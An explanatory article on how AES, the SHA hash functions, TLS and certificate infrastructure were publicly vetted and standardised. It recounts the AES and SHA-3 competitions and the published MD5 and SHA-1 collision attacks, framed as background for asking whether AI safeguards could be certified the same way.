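# How AES, hash functions, TLS and public-key infrastructure were standardised for worldwide reuse, and whether AI safety components could be

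## What is shared, and what "certified once" means

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information private and to expose forgery and tampering. Most digital communication uses a small set of shared components for this. They include the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher; the hash functions of the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) families; Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol for private connections; and public-key infrastructure, the system of certificates that lets a browser check whose key it is using. Specialists examined these components in public and standards bodies adopted them. Banks, phone makers and website owners now rely on them without repeating the examination.

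The same arrangement would be attractive for AI safety. Experts would examine a safeguard (a measure to stop an AI system from causing harm), and every developer could then adopt it. Whether that could work depends on what cryptographers examine and how long their conclusions remain valid.

### The building blocks

A cipher uses a key, which is a secret string of bits, to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. With a symmetric cipher such as AES, the same key reverses the process. AES encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It is a primitive, a basic algorithm from which people build larger systems. Used alone, AES always encrypts identical blocks to the same output under the same key, so patterns in a message could remain visible. Cryptographers therefore use it inside a "mode of operation" that mixes in a varying starting value.

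Two strangers who want to use a symmetric cipher must first find a way to share a key. According to NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, 1,000 parties who all want to talk privately in pairs need 499,500 keys. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, which others adopt by choice.) Public-key cryptography cuts the number to 1,000 pairs of keys for each purpose. Each party publishes one key of its pair and keeps the other private. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. In a digital signature, the holder signs with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. These methods are slow, so people mostly use them to set up a symmetric key and then switch to a symmetric cipher.

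A hash function takes an input of any length and produces a short output of fixed length, 256 bits for SHA-256. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. Signing software signs a document's hash instead of the whole document. A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new hash. To prevent this, the sender and receiver mix a shared secret key into the computation to produce a message authentication code.

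Users still need a way to check who owns a public key, because an impostor can publish one under a bank's name. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority (CA), that binds a public key to a name, such as a web address.

### One visit to a secure website

TLS uses all these pieces in a fixed sequence of messages. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international community of network designers, operators, vendors and researchers that writes the internet's protocols. Rescorla sets out the steps in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard.

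The browser first sends a random number, a list of the cipher-and-hash pairs it supports, and a "key share". Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the classic kind of key share in 1976. Both sides use the same large prime p and number g. The browser picks a secret a and sends g^a, computed modulo p; the server picks a secret b and sends g^b. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^ab. An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b but, if the numbers are large and well chosen, has no known practical way to compute g^ab from them on an ordinary computer. Older versions of TLS also let the browser pick a secret and encrypt it under the server's long-term public key. Version 1.3 dropped that option because anyone who later stole the server's private key could have decrypted recordings of old connections.

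Both sides then run the shared value through a hash-based function to derive their keys, and they encrypt everything that follows. At this point the browser has an encrypted connection but doesn't know who is at the other end. The server sends its certificate, then a signature over the whole exchange so far, then a message authentication code over the same exchange. The browser checks the CA's signature on the certificate and the name inside it. The server's signature shows that it holds the private key matching the certificate, and the authentication code confirms that both sides derived the same keys and that nobody altered the earlier messages. The browser replies with its own authentication code, and a symmetric cipher, often AES, encrypts the web page.

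Rescorla states exactly which properties TLS should provide, even against an attacker who controls the entire network. TLS does not hide how much data passes, and it leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of whatever runs on top of it. Its users therefore depend on other people for anything outside the stated properties.

### What "secure" means

Everyone who uses AES uses the same published algorithm, and only the keys differ. This division follows a rule for military ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, which said that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and take it to mean that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, quotes Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the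 system", and reads the rule as general advice to keep secrets few and easy to replace. If a key is stolen, only one user needs a new key, but if the algorithm itself were the secret, a single leak would force every user to switch to a new algorithm.

The principle also makes shared vetting possible, since a stranger can attack a published cipher without access to anyone's secrets. Two Belgians designed the cipher that won an international competition and became AES. In NIST's December 2001 announcement, *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, officials said the foreign design was not a worry because its full specification and rationale had been open to the public, and to the US National Security Agency, for more than three years.

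An attacker who knows the algorithm can always try every key. A scheme's security level is the number of steps the best known attack needs, expressed as a power of two, so 128 bits means about 2^128 steps. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES, had 56-bit keys. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need 2^128 / 2^56 = 2^72 seconds to try every 128-bit key, which NIST put at 149 trillion years, roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Each bit removed halves the time. At 80 bits, a level that NIST once approved and has since dropped, the same machine would finish in 2^24 seconds, or about 194 days.

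Such figures hold only while no known attack is better than trying every key, and they depend on how people assemble the whole system. Barker and Barker (2025), in the NIST draft *Recommendation for Key Management*, note that a 256-bit AES key gives no more than 128 bits of security if the method that established it offers only 128. They add that the estimates depend on rules for generating and handling keys, which users often break. They also report that progress in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number to measure security. For newer public-key schemes, NIST instead compares the difficulty of an attack with that of a reference task, such as searching for a 128-bit AES key.

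A security level measures the effort needed to break a scheme, and a security definition specifies what counts as breaking it. Cryptographers usually write the definition as a game. In the basic game for public-key encryption, a referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing is right half the time. The scheme meets the definition if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power does noticeably better. The definition is deliberately strict, since an attacker who learns even one useful bit about the message wins.

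Nobody can test all possible attackers, so cryptographers look for a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Taher Elgamal's 1985 encryption scheme is an example. The private key is a and the public key is g^a. To encrypt a message m, coded as a power of g, the sender picks a fresh secret b and sends the pair g^b and m × g^ab. The hard problem is to decide, given g^a, g^b and a third number T, whether T is g^ab or a random power of g.

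Now suppose that some attacker wins the game with probability 1/2 + ε. Someone who wants to solve the hard problem can put that attacker to use:

1. Give the attacker g^a as the public key and receive two messages.
2. Pick one of the two by a coin flip, call it m, and return the pair g^b and m × T.
3. If the attacker guesses the message correctly, answer that T was g^ab; otherwise answer that T was random.

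If T is g^ab, the pair is a real encryption and the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. If T is random, it masks the message completely and the attacker is right only half the time. The difference, ε, is the solver's advantage on the hard problem, so if no solver can have that advantage, no such attacker can exist.

The proof covers only that game. In a stricter game, the attacker may also ask the referee to decrypt any message except the one in question. Elgamal's scheme fails in this game because the attacker can multiply the second number of the pair by g, ask for the decryption of this altered message, receive m × g, and divide by g to recover m. The two games differ only in what the attacker may do, so a claim of security means very little without a definition attached.

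A reduction is also conditional, because the problem it assumes to be hard may turn out to be easy. The lowest-level primitives usually have no reduction. Confidence in AES or SHA-256 rests instead on years of failed attempts by capable people to break them. Reductions extend that confidence to the protocols built on these primitives. If cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure as long as its cipher and hash function are, codebreakers can concentrate on a few primitives instead of every product that uses them.

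### Vetted, validated, audited

People use "certified" loosely for three checks on different things. Outside experts vet an algorithm by publicly trying to break it. An accredited laboratory validates an implementation, a particular piece of software or hardware, by testing it against the standard. An auditor checks an organisation's conduct against rules.

The audit goes out of date soonest. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the baseline rules for issuing web certificates, and the main browser makers require the authorities they trust to be audited every year. An audit report covers a period that has already ended, and an authority that followed the rules throughout that period can lose control of its signing key a month later. Barker and Barker explain that whoever holds that key can create fraudulent certificates. If the key belongs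 to a root authority, which sits at the top of the system, everyone who relies on it has to install a replacement.

Validation lasts longer, but each validation covers only one product. It is needed because code can implement a correct algorithm and still be faulty, for instance by leaking information about the key while it runs. US federal agencies must therefore use both an approved algorithm and a validated implementation of it. According to NIST's *AES Development*, more than 5,700 implementations of AES, a single vetted design, had passed validation by 2020. After five years NIST moves the certificate of a cryptographic module, the tested unit of hardware or software, to a "historical" list. It does not revoke the certificate, but agencies should not put the module into new systems. A rule change can have the same effect on a whole generation of products. NIST set 21 September 2026 as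 the last day on which agencies could choose modules certified under the older testing standard, FIPS 140-2, for new systems.

Vetting an algorithm comes closest to happening "once", because the algorithm is the same wherever people use it. AES is the same mathematical function in a bank's data centre as in a cheap phone, so an attack on that function would affect both. Other standards bodies can therefore reuse the result of the vetting. The IETF builds NIST's algorithms into its protocols, and the International Organization for Standardization usually takes them into its own standards. According to NIST, an agency manager who is not a cryptographer can choose an approved algorithm and key length knowing that experts have found them adequate and that the public has had a long chance to object.

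Even so, the verdict can be revised. According to its *Background and Approach*, NIST aims to review each of its cryptographic publications at least every five years, with two rounds of public comment before it decides whether to reaffirm, revise or withdraw the publication. AES was the first standard to go through this process, in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021). NIST later improved the standard's definitions and typesetting but did not change the 2001 algorithm.

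NIST approved DES in July 1977 and reaffirmed it several times. By the late 1990s specialised machines could recover a DES key in a few hours, and in 2005 the agency withdrew its approval. The withdrawal could not protect messages already sent. Anyone who had recorded DES traffic in the 1980s could read it once the hardware was available, so Barker and Barker advise organisations to treat anything a broken algorithm has protected as suspect.

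## AES: a cipher chosen by public competition

Some cryptographers had distrusted DES, the cipher that AES replaced, from the start. IBM designed it in the 1970s for NIST's predecessor, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, advised on it. The published standard set out every step of the algorithm, but the designers kept secret their reasons for choosing the values in its substitution tables. Some outsiders suspected that the tables hid a back door, a deliberate weakness known only to its creators, though nobody has found one.

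The argument over key length was easier to settle. Smid (2021), who led the AES work at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that a 1977 government workshop judged 48 bits too short, 56 bits acceptable and 64 bits better. DES kept its 56 bits, and Diffie and Hellman continued to object. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1997 thousands of people pooled their computers and took 96 days to find a DES key by trying possible values. In 1998 two companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine called Deep Crack that found one in 56 hours. Early the next year Deep Crack and a network of volunteers' computers together halved that time.

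Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys, could fill the gap. It raised the security level to about 112 bits but took three times as long as DES, and it kept DES's 64-bit blocks, which were also becoming a weakness.

The US government had already tried one replacement, SKIPJACK, a secret cipher with an 80-bit key that it announced in 1993. The cipher was built into a tamper-resistant chip that let officials with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts examined the cipher and reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but according to Smid, few people changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the key-recovery protocol, and demand for the products stayed low. NIST concluded that a cipher designed and judged by the government alone would struggle to win acceptance.

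### The competition

In January 1997 NIST announced its plan and asked for comments on the requirements. It wanted to avoid another fight over key length, so it put that question to an open workshop in April. It issued the formal call for ciphers in September. Entrants had to submit a cipher with the block size and three key lengths that AES now has, along with a full specification, working code and their own analysis of known attacks. The winning algorithm would be public and royalty-free worldwide.

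NIST had no money to pay outside codebreakers, so it offered the winner the honour of becoming the standard and everyone else good material for research papers. Few academics came to the April workshop, so NIST held its later meetings just before or after research conferences they already attended.

NSA's role was harder to settle. If the agency entered a cipher and won, foreign cryptographers might think the contest was rigged. NSA chose not to enter. NIST also worried that NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, which would force NIST to mark the candidate down without giving a reason. Smid writes that the agencies discussed this possibility and found no good solution, but it never arose.

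NIST received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete, from designers in twelve countries. About 200 people came to the first conference, in California in August 1998, where the designers presented their ciphers and cryptographers in the audience proposed attacks on the spot. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen. Attendees in Rome filled in a feedback form on which candidates should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes for and 1 against, while LOKI97, an Australian cipher, got 1 for and 86 against. NIST treated the form as unofficial, but the five finalists it named that August were the five that had ranked highest on the form.

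The finalists then faced a second round of attacks. NIST received 37 papers for its third conference, held in New York in April 2000, and 136 sets of public comments. In its *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, NIST reported comments from more than 40 countries over the whole contest and said the process was long because "there is no simple way to determine if an algorithm is secure".

In New York, a panel of the finalists' designers said which cipher they would choose if they could not choose their own. Rijmen named RC6, and the other four named Rijndael, provided it ran for at least 18 rounds, well above the number its designers had specified.

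### How Rijndael works

Each finalist repeats a fairly simple transformation, called a round, many times. Rijndael arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square of four rows and four columns. A procedure called the key schedule expands the user's key into a series of 16-byte subkeys. The cipher combines the first subkey with the block and then begins its rounds, each of which has four steps:

1. **SubBytes** replaces every byte with another, taken from a fixed table of 256 entries.
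2. **ShiftRows** leaves the first row alone and moves the second row one place to the left, the third row two places and the fourth row three. Bytes that drop off the left end come back on the right.
3. **MixColumns** replaces each column with a mixture of its own four bytes. If the column holds a, b, c and d, the new top byte is 2a + 3b + c + d, and the other three follow the same pattern with the multipliers moved along. The sums and products follow the rules of a finite field, a number system that here has exactly 256 elements, so every result is again one byte.
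4. **AddRoundKey** combines the block with the next subkey, flipping each bit of the block where the subkey has a 1.

The last round leaves out MixColumns. Every step is reversible, so anyone with the key can decrypt by undoing the steps in reverse order.

ShiftRows, MixColumns and AddRoundKey are linear or nearly so. Without SubBytes, an attacker could write the cipher as linear equations and solve them for the key. ShiftRows and MixColumns spread each change across the block. If two messages differ in one byte, MixColumns spreads the difference to the four bytes of one column in the first round. In the second round, ShiftRows moves those four bytes into four different columns, and MixColumns spreads each of them down its column, so all 16 bytes now depend on the one that changed.

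The SubBytes table has a published formula, which takes the byte's multiplicative inverse in the finite field and then applies a fixed rearrangement of its bits. Having a published formula dealt with the suspicion that had followed DES. NIST's own account of its decision, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), notes that such a structure might conceivably help an attacker but is in plain view, unlike a back door. Rijndael's designers added that anyone who distrusted the table could replace it. One critic argued that the tidy algebra was itself a danger, because an attacker might turn several rounds into equations small enough to solve. Nobody had built such an attack when NIST made its choice.

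Rijndael runs for 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. In NIST's statistical tests, its output was indistinguishable from random data after only three rounds, but those tests are weak, and codebreakers found attacks on versions with more rounds. They usually attack a shortened version of a cipher and then try to extend the attack to more rounds. Daemen and Rijmen published the first such attack on Rijndael themselves. Against four rounds, it needs 2^9 messages chosen by the attacker and about as many steps. It takes 2^40 steps against five rounds and 2^72 against six, which other researchers cut to 2^44.

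Attacks become much harder at seven rounds. With a 128-bit key, the best attack in 2000 needed 2^120 steps and the encryptions of all but 1/512 of the 2^128 possible blocks. An attacker with that much data could decrypt almost any block by looking it up and would hardly need the key. With a 256-bit key, researchers could attack nine of the fourteen rounds, but only by assuming that the attacker could also get encryptions under 255 other keys related to the secret one.

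A cipher's security margin is the number of rounds between the strongest version that anyone has broken and the version in use. For Rijndael with a 128-bit key, it was three rounds out of ten. Nechvatal and colleagues treated it only as a first approximation. A simple cipher attracts more attackers, so attacks tend to reach more of its rounds in a short contest, and a round of one cipher may do twice as much work as a round of another.

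### Why NIST chose it

The selection team put security first and considered cost and practicality together afterwards. It rejected a points system because public comments showed little agreement on how to weight the criteria. The table below draws on figures that Nechvatal and colleagues collected. Speed tier 1 is the fastest.

| Finalist | Submitted by | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin | Software speed tier |
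|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 11 of 16 core rounds, outer layers removed | High | 2 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 15 of 20 | Adequate | 1 |
| Rijndael | Daemen and Rijmen | 7 of 10 (128-bit key), 9 of 14 (256-bit key) | Adequate | 1 |
| Serpent | Anderson, Biham and Knudsen | 9 of 32 | High | 3 |
| Twofish | Schneier and colleagues | 6 of 16 | High | 2 |

Nobody had broken the full version of any finalist, and the team judged all five secure enough, so it chose among them on the secondary criteria. Serpent would probably have won on security margin alone, since it had more than three times as many rounds as anyone had attacked, but it was the slowest of the five in software. Several commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to Rijndael instead. The team declined because it would have had to estimate or repeat the speed measurements, the commenters did not agree on how many rounds to add,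 and Daemen and Rijmen considered Rijndael's margin sufficient.

Rijndael's strength was that it ran well on almost every platform. In one test on a smart card with an 8-bit processor, it set up a key and encrypted a block in 35,000 processor cycles, using 66 bytes of working memory. Twofish, the next fastest, took 60,000 cycles, and Serpent took 219,000. MARS needed 572 bytes of memory.

Chip designers care about area as well as speed, since a circuit twice the size typically costs more than twice as much. In a study based on a Mitsubishi Electric chip process, Rijndael encrypted 1,950 megabits per second with about 612,000 logic gates. Serpent reached 931 megabits per second with 503,000 gates, and MARS reached 225 with 2.9 million. But when NSA simulated circuits that work on many blocks at once, Serpent was faster, at 8,030 megabits per second against Rijndael's 5,163.

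NIST could have ruled out a candidate over royalties. Entrants had to list every patent they knew might cover their cipher and promise in writing to charge nothing if they won. NIST also asked the public to report other patents, and warned that it might use antitrust law against anyone who hid one and later tried to enforce it. In the end, patents gave NIST no reason to prefer one finalist over another.

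The team also had to decide how many winners to name. Some commenters feared that if everybody used one cipher, a single discovery would put critical data at risk everywhere. Manufacturers replied that they would have to build every approved cipher, including any "backup", into every product. Most people at the New York conference wanted one winner, and NIST agreed. It expected Triple DES and other ciphers to stay in products as a fallback.

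NIST announced Rijndael as the winner on 2 October 2000. In *Commerce Department Announces Winner of Global Information Security Competition*, it credited the cipher with "the best combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementability and flexibility". After another round of public comment, NIST published the standard as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 197 on 26 November 2001.

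### How it has held up

The algorithm has held up well. Cryptanalysts have published attacks on the full cipher with a 128-bit key that take fewer steps than trying every key, but only by a small factor, and the work is still far beyond any computer. The three-round security margin that worried some people in 2000 has been enough so far.

The evaluators did make a serious mistake about software. To run AES quickly on an ordinary processor, programmers merge most of a round into lookups in a few large tables. In the first round, each lookup position is a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a lookup is faster if that part of the table is already there. An attacker who knows the messages and times many encryptions can work out which positions the program probably used, and from them the bytes of the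 key. Another program on the same machine can learn similar information by checking which parts of the cache AES has changed. A leak like this from a running device is called a side channel.

Timing attacks were already known in 2000, and Nechvatal and colleagues discussed them over several pages, but they listed table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". In *Cryptographic competitions*, a sceptical survey of how far such contests reduce risk, Bernstein (2024) points out that this was wrong and still causes security problems. The mistake also favoured the winner, because NIST counted it as an advantage of Rijndael that its operations were among the easiest to defend against such attacks.

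The leak comes from the program and the processor, not from the mathematical function that the codebreakers examined. A programmer can prevent it by writing AES without lookups that depend on secret data, though this usually makes the code slower. Nechvatal and colleagues had warned that timing attacks depend on the implementation. A bank could not learn from three years of public attacks on the algorithm whether its own AES code leaked secret data.

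### What the standard was worth

NIST later paid for an estimate of AES's economic benefit. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017*, surveyed organisations that make or use encryption about what they would have spent if AES had never existed. The avoided costs included those of slower processing, keeping incompatible ciphers working together, data breaches and duplicated work on standards. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, quotes their economy-wide estimate of about $251 billion in benefits, in 2017 present value, against $127 million in costs to NIST.

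Most of that total is extrapolation. Of the 169 organisations that answered, 74 gave figures that the economists could convert into dollar values, and only four of those were public bodies. The benefits to those 74 came to about 29 times NIST's costs. Extending the estimate to all 169 raised the ratio to 70, and extending it to whole sectors of the US economy raised it to 1,976. The costs are the same in each calculation, so the benefits reported by respondents make up about 1.5 per cent of the headline figure. The rest depends on whether the organisations that chose to answer resemble the others in their sectors.

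The estimate also depends on a guess by Leech and colleagues that, without AES, the market would have split among several ciphers until about 2005 and then settled on something like Camellia, a Japanese cipher published in 2000. Of their respondents, 71 per cent expected some kind of fragmentation, and 19 per cent thought industry would have united around another strong cipher. Leech and colleagues also interviewed experts, some of whom doubted that Camellia would have existed without the AES contest.

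NIST presented $250 billion as a minimum, and Leech and colleagues also thought they had underestimated the benefits. The survey does not support that much confidence in the largest figure. The smallest figure, a return of 29 to 1, is easier to defend and still very high for a public programme.

### From a US standard to a worldwide one

Standards bodies outside the US government chose to adopt AES. Smid reports that the International Organization for Standardization included AES in a standard, although it had earlier decided that ciphers should not be standardised. AES became the preferred cipher for secure Wi-Fi, and the IETF required software that implements TLS 1.2 to support it. In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, though NSA still had to review each product. Any AES key length was allowed for information up to SECRET, while TOP SECRET required 192 or 256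 bits.

Adoption was slower than this list suggests. The private organisations surveyed by Leech and colleagues began using AES in their data centres in 2010 on average, and finished converting them in 2014. Many had to schedule hardware or software upgrades first. Leech and colleagues also found less demand than they had expected for anything stronger than Triple DES.

Intel, AMD, IBM and the makers of SPARC processors then added instructions to their chips that carry out parts of AES directly. These instructions make encryption much faster and remove the table lookups that leak information through the cache. Programs can use them without any change to the standard.

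AES ran slowly on cheap devices without such instructions, although NIST had chosen it for running well everywhere. Bernstein describes how Google required Android devices to encrypt their storage from 2015 but exempted those that ran AES too slowly. On the ARM Cortex-A7, a processor used in more than a billion smartphones, AES decrypted stored data at 20 megabytes per second. In 2019 Google introduced a different scheme, Adiantum, which decrypted it at 112 megabytes per second on the same chip, and began encrypting those devices too.

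NIST later revised the standard without changing the algorithm. It also opened a similar competition for a new hash function in November 2007, after researchers had broken or weakened several widely used ones.

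## Hash functions: broken standards and their replacements

The most important broken hash functions were MD5 and SHA-1. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, announced MD5 in 1991, and it became the usual choice for digital signatures. NIST made SHA-1 a federal standard in 1995. Both had been used across the internet for about a decade when a group led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found ways to attack them.

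### Collisions and the birthday bound

A hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share a hash. Two such inputs form a collision, and a hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. Because signing software signs only the hash, an attacker who has a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the harmful one.

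Finding a collision is much easier than finding an input with one particular hash. If the hash has n bits, each guess at a particular hash succeeds with probability 1/2^n, so an attacker needs about 2^n guesses. An attacker looking for any collision can compare every hash with every other. N hashes form about N²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/2^n, so a match becomes likely when N reaches roughly 2^(n/2). For the same reason, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, since 23 people form 253 pairs. Cryptographers therefore call 2^(n/2) the birthday bound. It is about 2^64 steps for MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes, and about 2^80 for SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes. Cryptographers consider a hash function's collision resistance broken once somebody finds a method that takes substantially fewer steps.

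MD5 and SHA-1 both use the Merkle–Damgård construction. They split the message into 512-bit blocks, and a compression function mixes each block in turn into a fixed-length internal state. The state after the last block is the hash. If two messages of equal length reach the same state partway through and are identical from there on, their hashes will be the same. An attacker who has created one collision can therefore add the same ending to both messages, whatever it is, and their hashes will still match.

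### MD5: from a laboratory result to forged signatures

Wang and Hongbo Yu presented a collision for MD5 in August 2004. Their method uses two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and tracks how those differences spread through the compression function. The first blocks of the two messages leave a small, known difference in the state, and the second blocks cancel it. By 2008 an ordinary PC could produce such a collision in seconds.

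These collisions were awkward to exploit because the two messages had to begin identically and the blocks in which they differed looked like random noise. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang hid the noise inside public keys, which look random anyway. They produced two certificates with the same MD5 hash and different keys, but both carried the same name, so an impostor gained little. In 2007 Marc Stevens removed the need for identical beginnings with a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks any two beginnings and computes a block of noise to add to each so that the hashes match.

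Stevens and six others then used the technique against a working certificate authority. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how they collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and 97 per cent of those came from one company, RapidSSL. Six authorities had issued MD5 certificates in 2008, four years after Wang's result.

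The team planned to buy an ordinary website certificate whose hash matched that of a second certificate, which RapidSSL would never see. To compute the collision, they had to predict everything RapidSSL would write near the start of the real certificate, including its serial number and its validity period to the second. Both were predictable because RapidSSL numbered certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer's last click.

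The team bought a certificate on a Thursday night to read the current serial number and picked a target about 1,000 higher for Sunday night. A cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles spent about 18 hours on the main part of the collision search, and a PC finished the job. On Sunday the team bought certificates until the counter stood just below the target, then sent the prepared request at the chosen second. The first three weekend attempts failed because of bad timing or other customers' orders, and the fourth succeeded. The certificates cost $657 in total.

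RapidSSL's signature was also valid on the second certificate, which declared its holder to be a certificate authority. The team could have used it to issue certificates for any website, and every common browser would have accepted them. A bank could not protect itself by using a sound hash function in its own certificate, because browsers accepted signatures from every authority on their lists. Sotirov and colleagues dated the forged certificate to August 2004, so that browsers would reject it as expired, and kept its private key secret. Random serial numbers would have stopped the attack, but the team called such measures "mere band-aids" and told authorities to abandon MD5.

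Attackers used the same idea in Flame, a spying program that security researchers discovered in May 2012. It had infected computers mainly in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. An infected machine could pose as Microsoft's update server to other computers on its local network and send them a copy of Flame as a signed Windows update. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, trace the signature to a chosen-prefix collision on MD5. Microsoft had been moving new signatures to better hash functions since at least 2008, but had overlooked a licensing service that still signed with MD5.

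Investigators had only one of Flame's two colliding certificates. Stevens reconstructed the colliding part of the other and found that Flame's makers had not used his published method. CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, announced that the new variant had required "world-class cryptanalysis". But Stevens and Fillinger later found that their closest reconstruction of the attack took about 2^49.3 steps, or 40,000 hours on one processor core, some 27 times as many as the 2^44.6 or so needed by the best published method. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state had built Flame, and the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that it was a joint American and Israeli project.

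Cryptographers often worry that intelligence agencies know attacks that the public does not, and Flame's makers had an unpublished one. However, Fillinger and Stevens saw no sign that its techniques were better than the public ones. Flame's victims were vulnerable because one forgotten service still used an algorithm that outside researchers had publicly broken eight years earlier.

### SHA-1 takes longer to fall

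The NSA designed SHA-1, and NIST adopted it without a competition. NIST published the first version, called SHA, in 1993 and replaced it with SHA-1 two years later. SHA-1 differs from SHA only by a small rotation of bits in the step that expands each message block. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) explains that early attacks that could break SHA failed on SHA-1 because the rotation makes differences spread further.

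In 2005 Wang's group described a theoretical attack that they estimated would find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 steps, some 2,000 times fewer than the birthday bound, but nobody carried it out for twelve years. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* blames this delay for much of industry's reluctance to replace SHA-1, since a collision seemed impractical.

In 2017 Stevens, Karpman and colleagues at CWI and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They estimated that this took 2^63 SHA-1 computations. The birthday bound is 2^80, so their attack needed 2^80 / 2^63 = 2^17, or about 131,000, times fewer computations. Their hardware estimates give a similar ratio. The attack would need 110 graphics processors running for a year, and a plain birthday search would need 12 million for the same time. Finding an MD5 collision took 30 seconds on a smartphone.

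In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. By their count, which is normalised to one model of graphics processor, it took about 2^63.4 steps. The 2017 attack had taken 2^64.7 on the same measure, so the more dangerous attack now needed less computation than the simple one had. They rented 900 graphics processors for two months for $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

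"SHA-1 is a Shambles" demonstrates a collision attack on PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email in which people vouch for one another's keys. The attack uses two keys, one with a victim's name and the other with the attacker's name and photograph, made so that the data to be signed for each has the same hash. Anyone who honestly vouched for the attacker's key would unknowingly vouch for the key in the victim's name too.

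Combining the two broken functions would not have helped much. Signing the MD5 and SHA-1 hashes side by side gives 288 bits of output, so a generic birthday attack would take about 2^144 steps. The cryptographer Antoine Joux had found a much faster attack. The attacker finds 64 SHA-1 collisions in a row, each starting from the internal state where the previous one ended. Choosing either block from each colliding pair gives 2^64 different messages with the same SHA-1 hash. Two of those messages will probably share an MD5 hash as well, because MD5's birthday bound is also about 2^64. Leurent and Peyrin estimated that the whole attack would take about 2^67 steps and cost $720,000.

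### SHA-2 and the search for an alternative

NIST already had a replacement in the SHA-2 family, which it introduced in 2001 and which includes SHA-256 and SHA-512. The NSA had again designed the functions without a competition, and they use the Merkle–Damgård construction and the same kinds of operations as SHA-1. After Wang's attacks, cryptographers feared that SHA-2 would be broken too. NIST held workshops on the problem in 2005 and 2006, then opened a competition for a new function, SHA-3.

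The fear has not come true. By 2012 the best practical collision attack on SHA-256 had reached 24 of its 64 steps, and nobody has since published a collision for the full function. SHA-2 is hard to reconcile with the view that only open competitions produce sound standards, because outsiders had no part in designing it and have had a quarter of a century to attack it.

NIST modelled the new contest on the one for AES. It called for entries in November 2007, received 64 by October 2008 and accepted 51 for the first round. It cut the field to 14 in July 2009 and to five finalists in December 2010. Between rounds, designers could make small changes, called tweaks. A tweak can repair a weakness, but it can also make earlier attacks less informative, because they targeted the previous version of the function.

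Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012) explain NIST's decision in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*. To estimate each finalist's security margin, they looked for the collision-type attack that reached the most rounds in fewer steps than a birthday search. Some of these attacks produced only near-collisions, in which the two outputs agree in most bits.

| Function | Rounds attacked | Share of rounds | Part attacked | Steps needed |
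|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE | 4 of 14 | 29% | Compression function | 2^21 |
| Grøstl | 6 of 10 | 60% | Compression function | 2^120 |
| JH | 26 of 42 | 62% | Compression function | 2^112 |
| Keccak | 5 of 24 | 21% | Whole hash function | Carried out |
| Skein | 32 of 72 | 44% | Compression function | 2^105 |
| SHA-2, for comparison | 24 of 64 | 38% | Whole hash function | Carried out |

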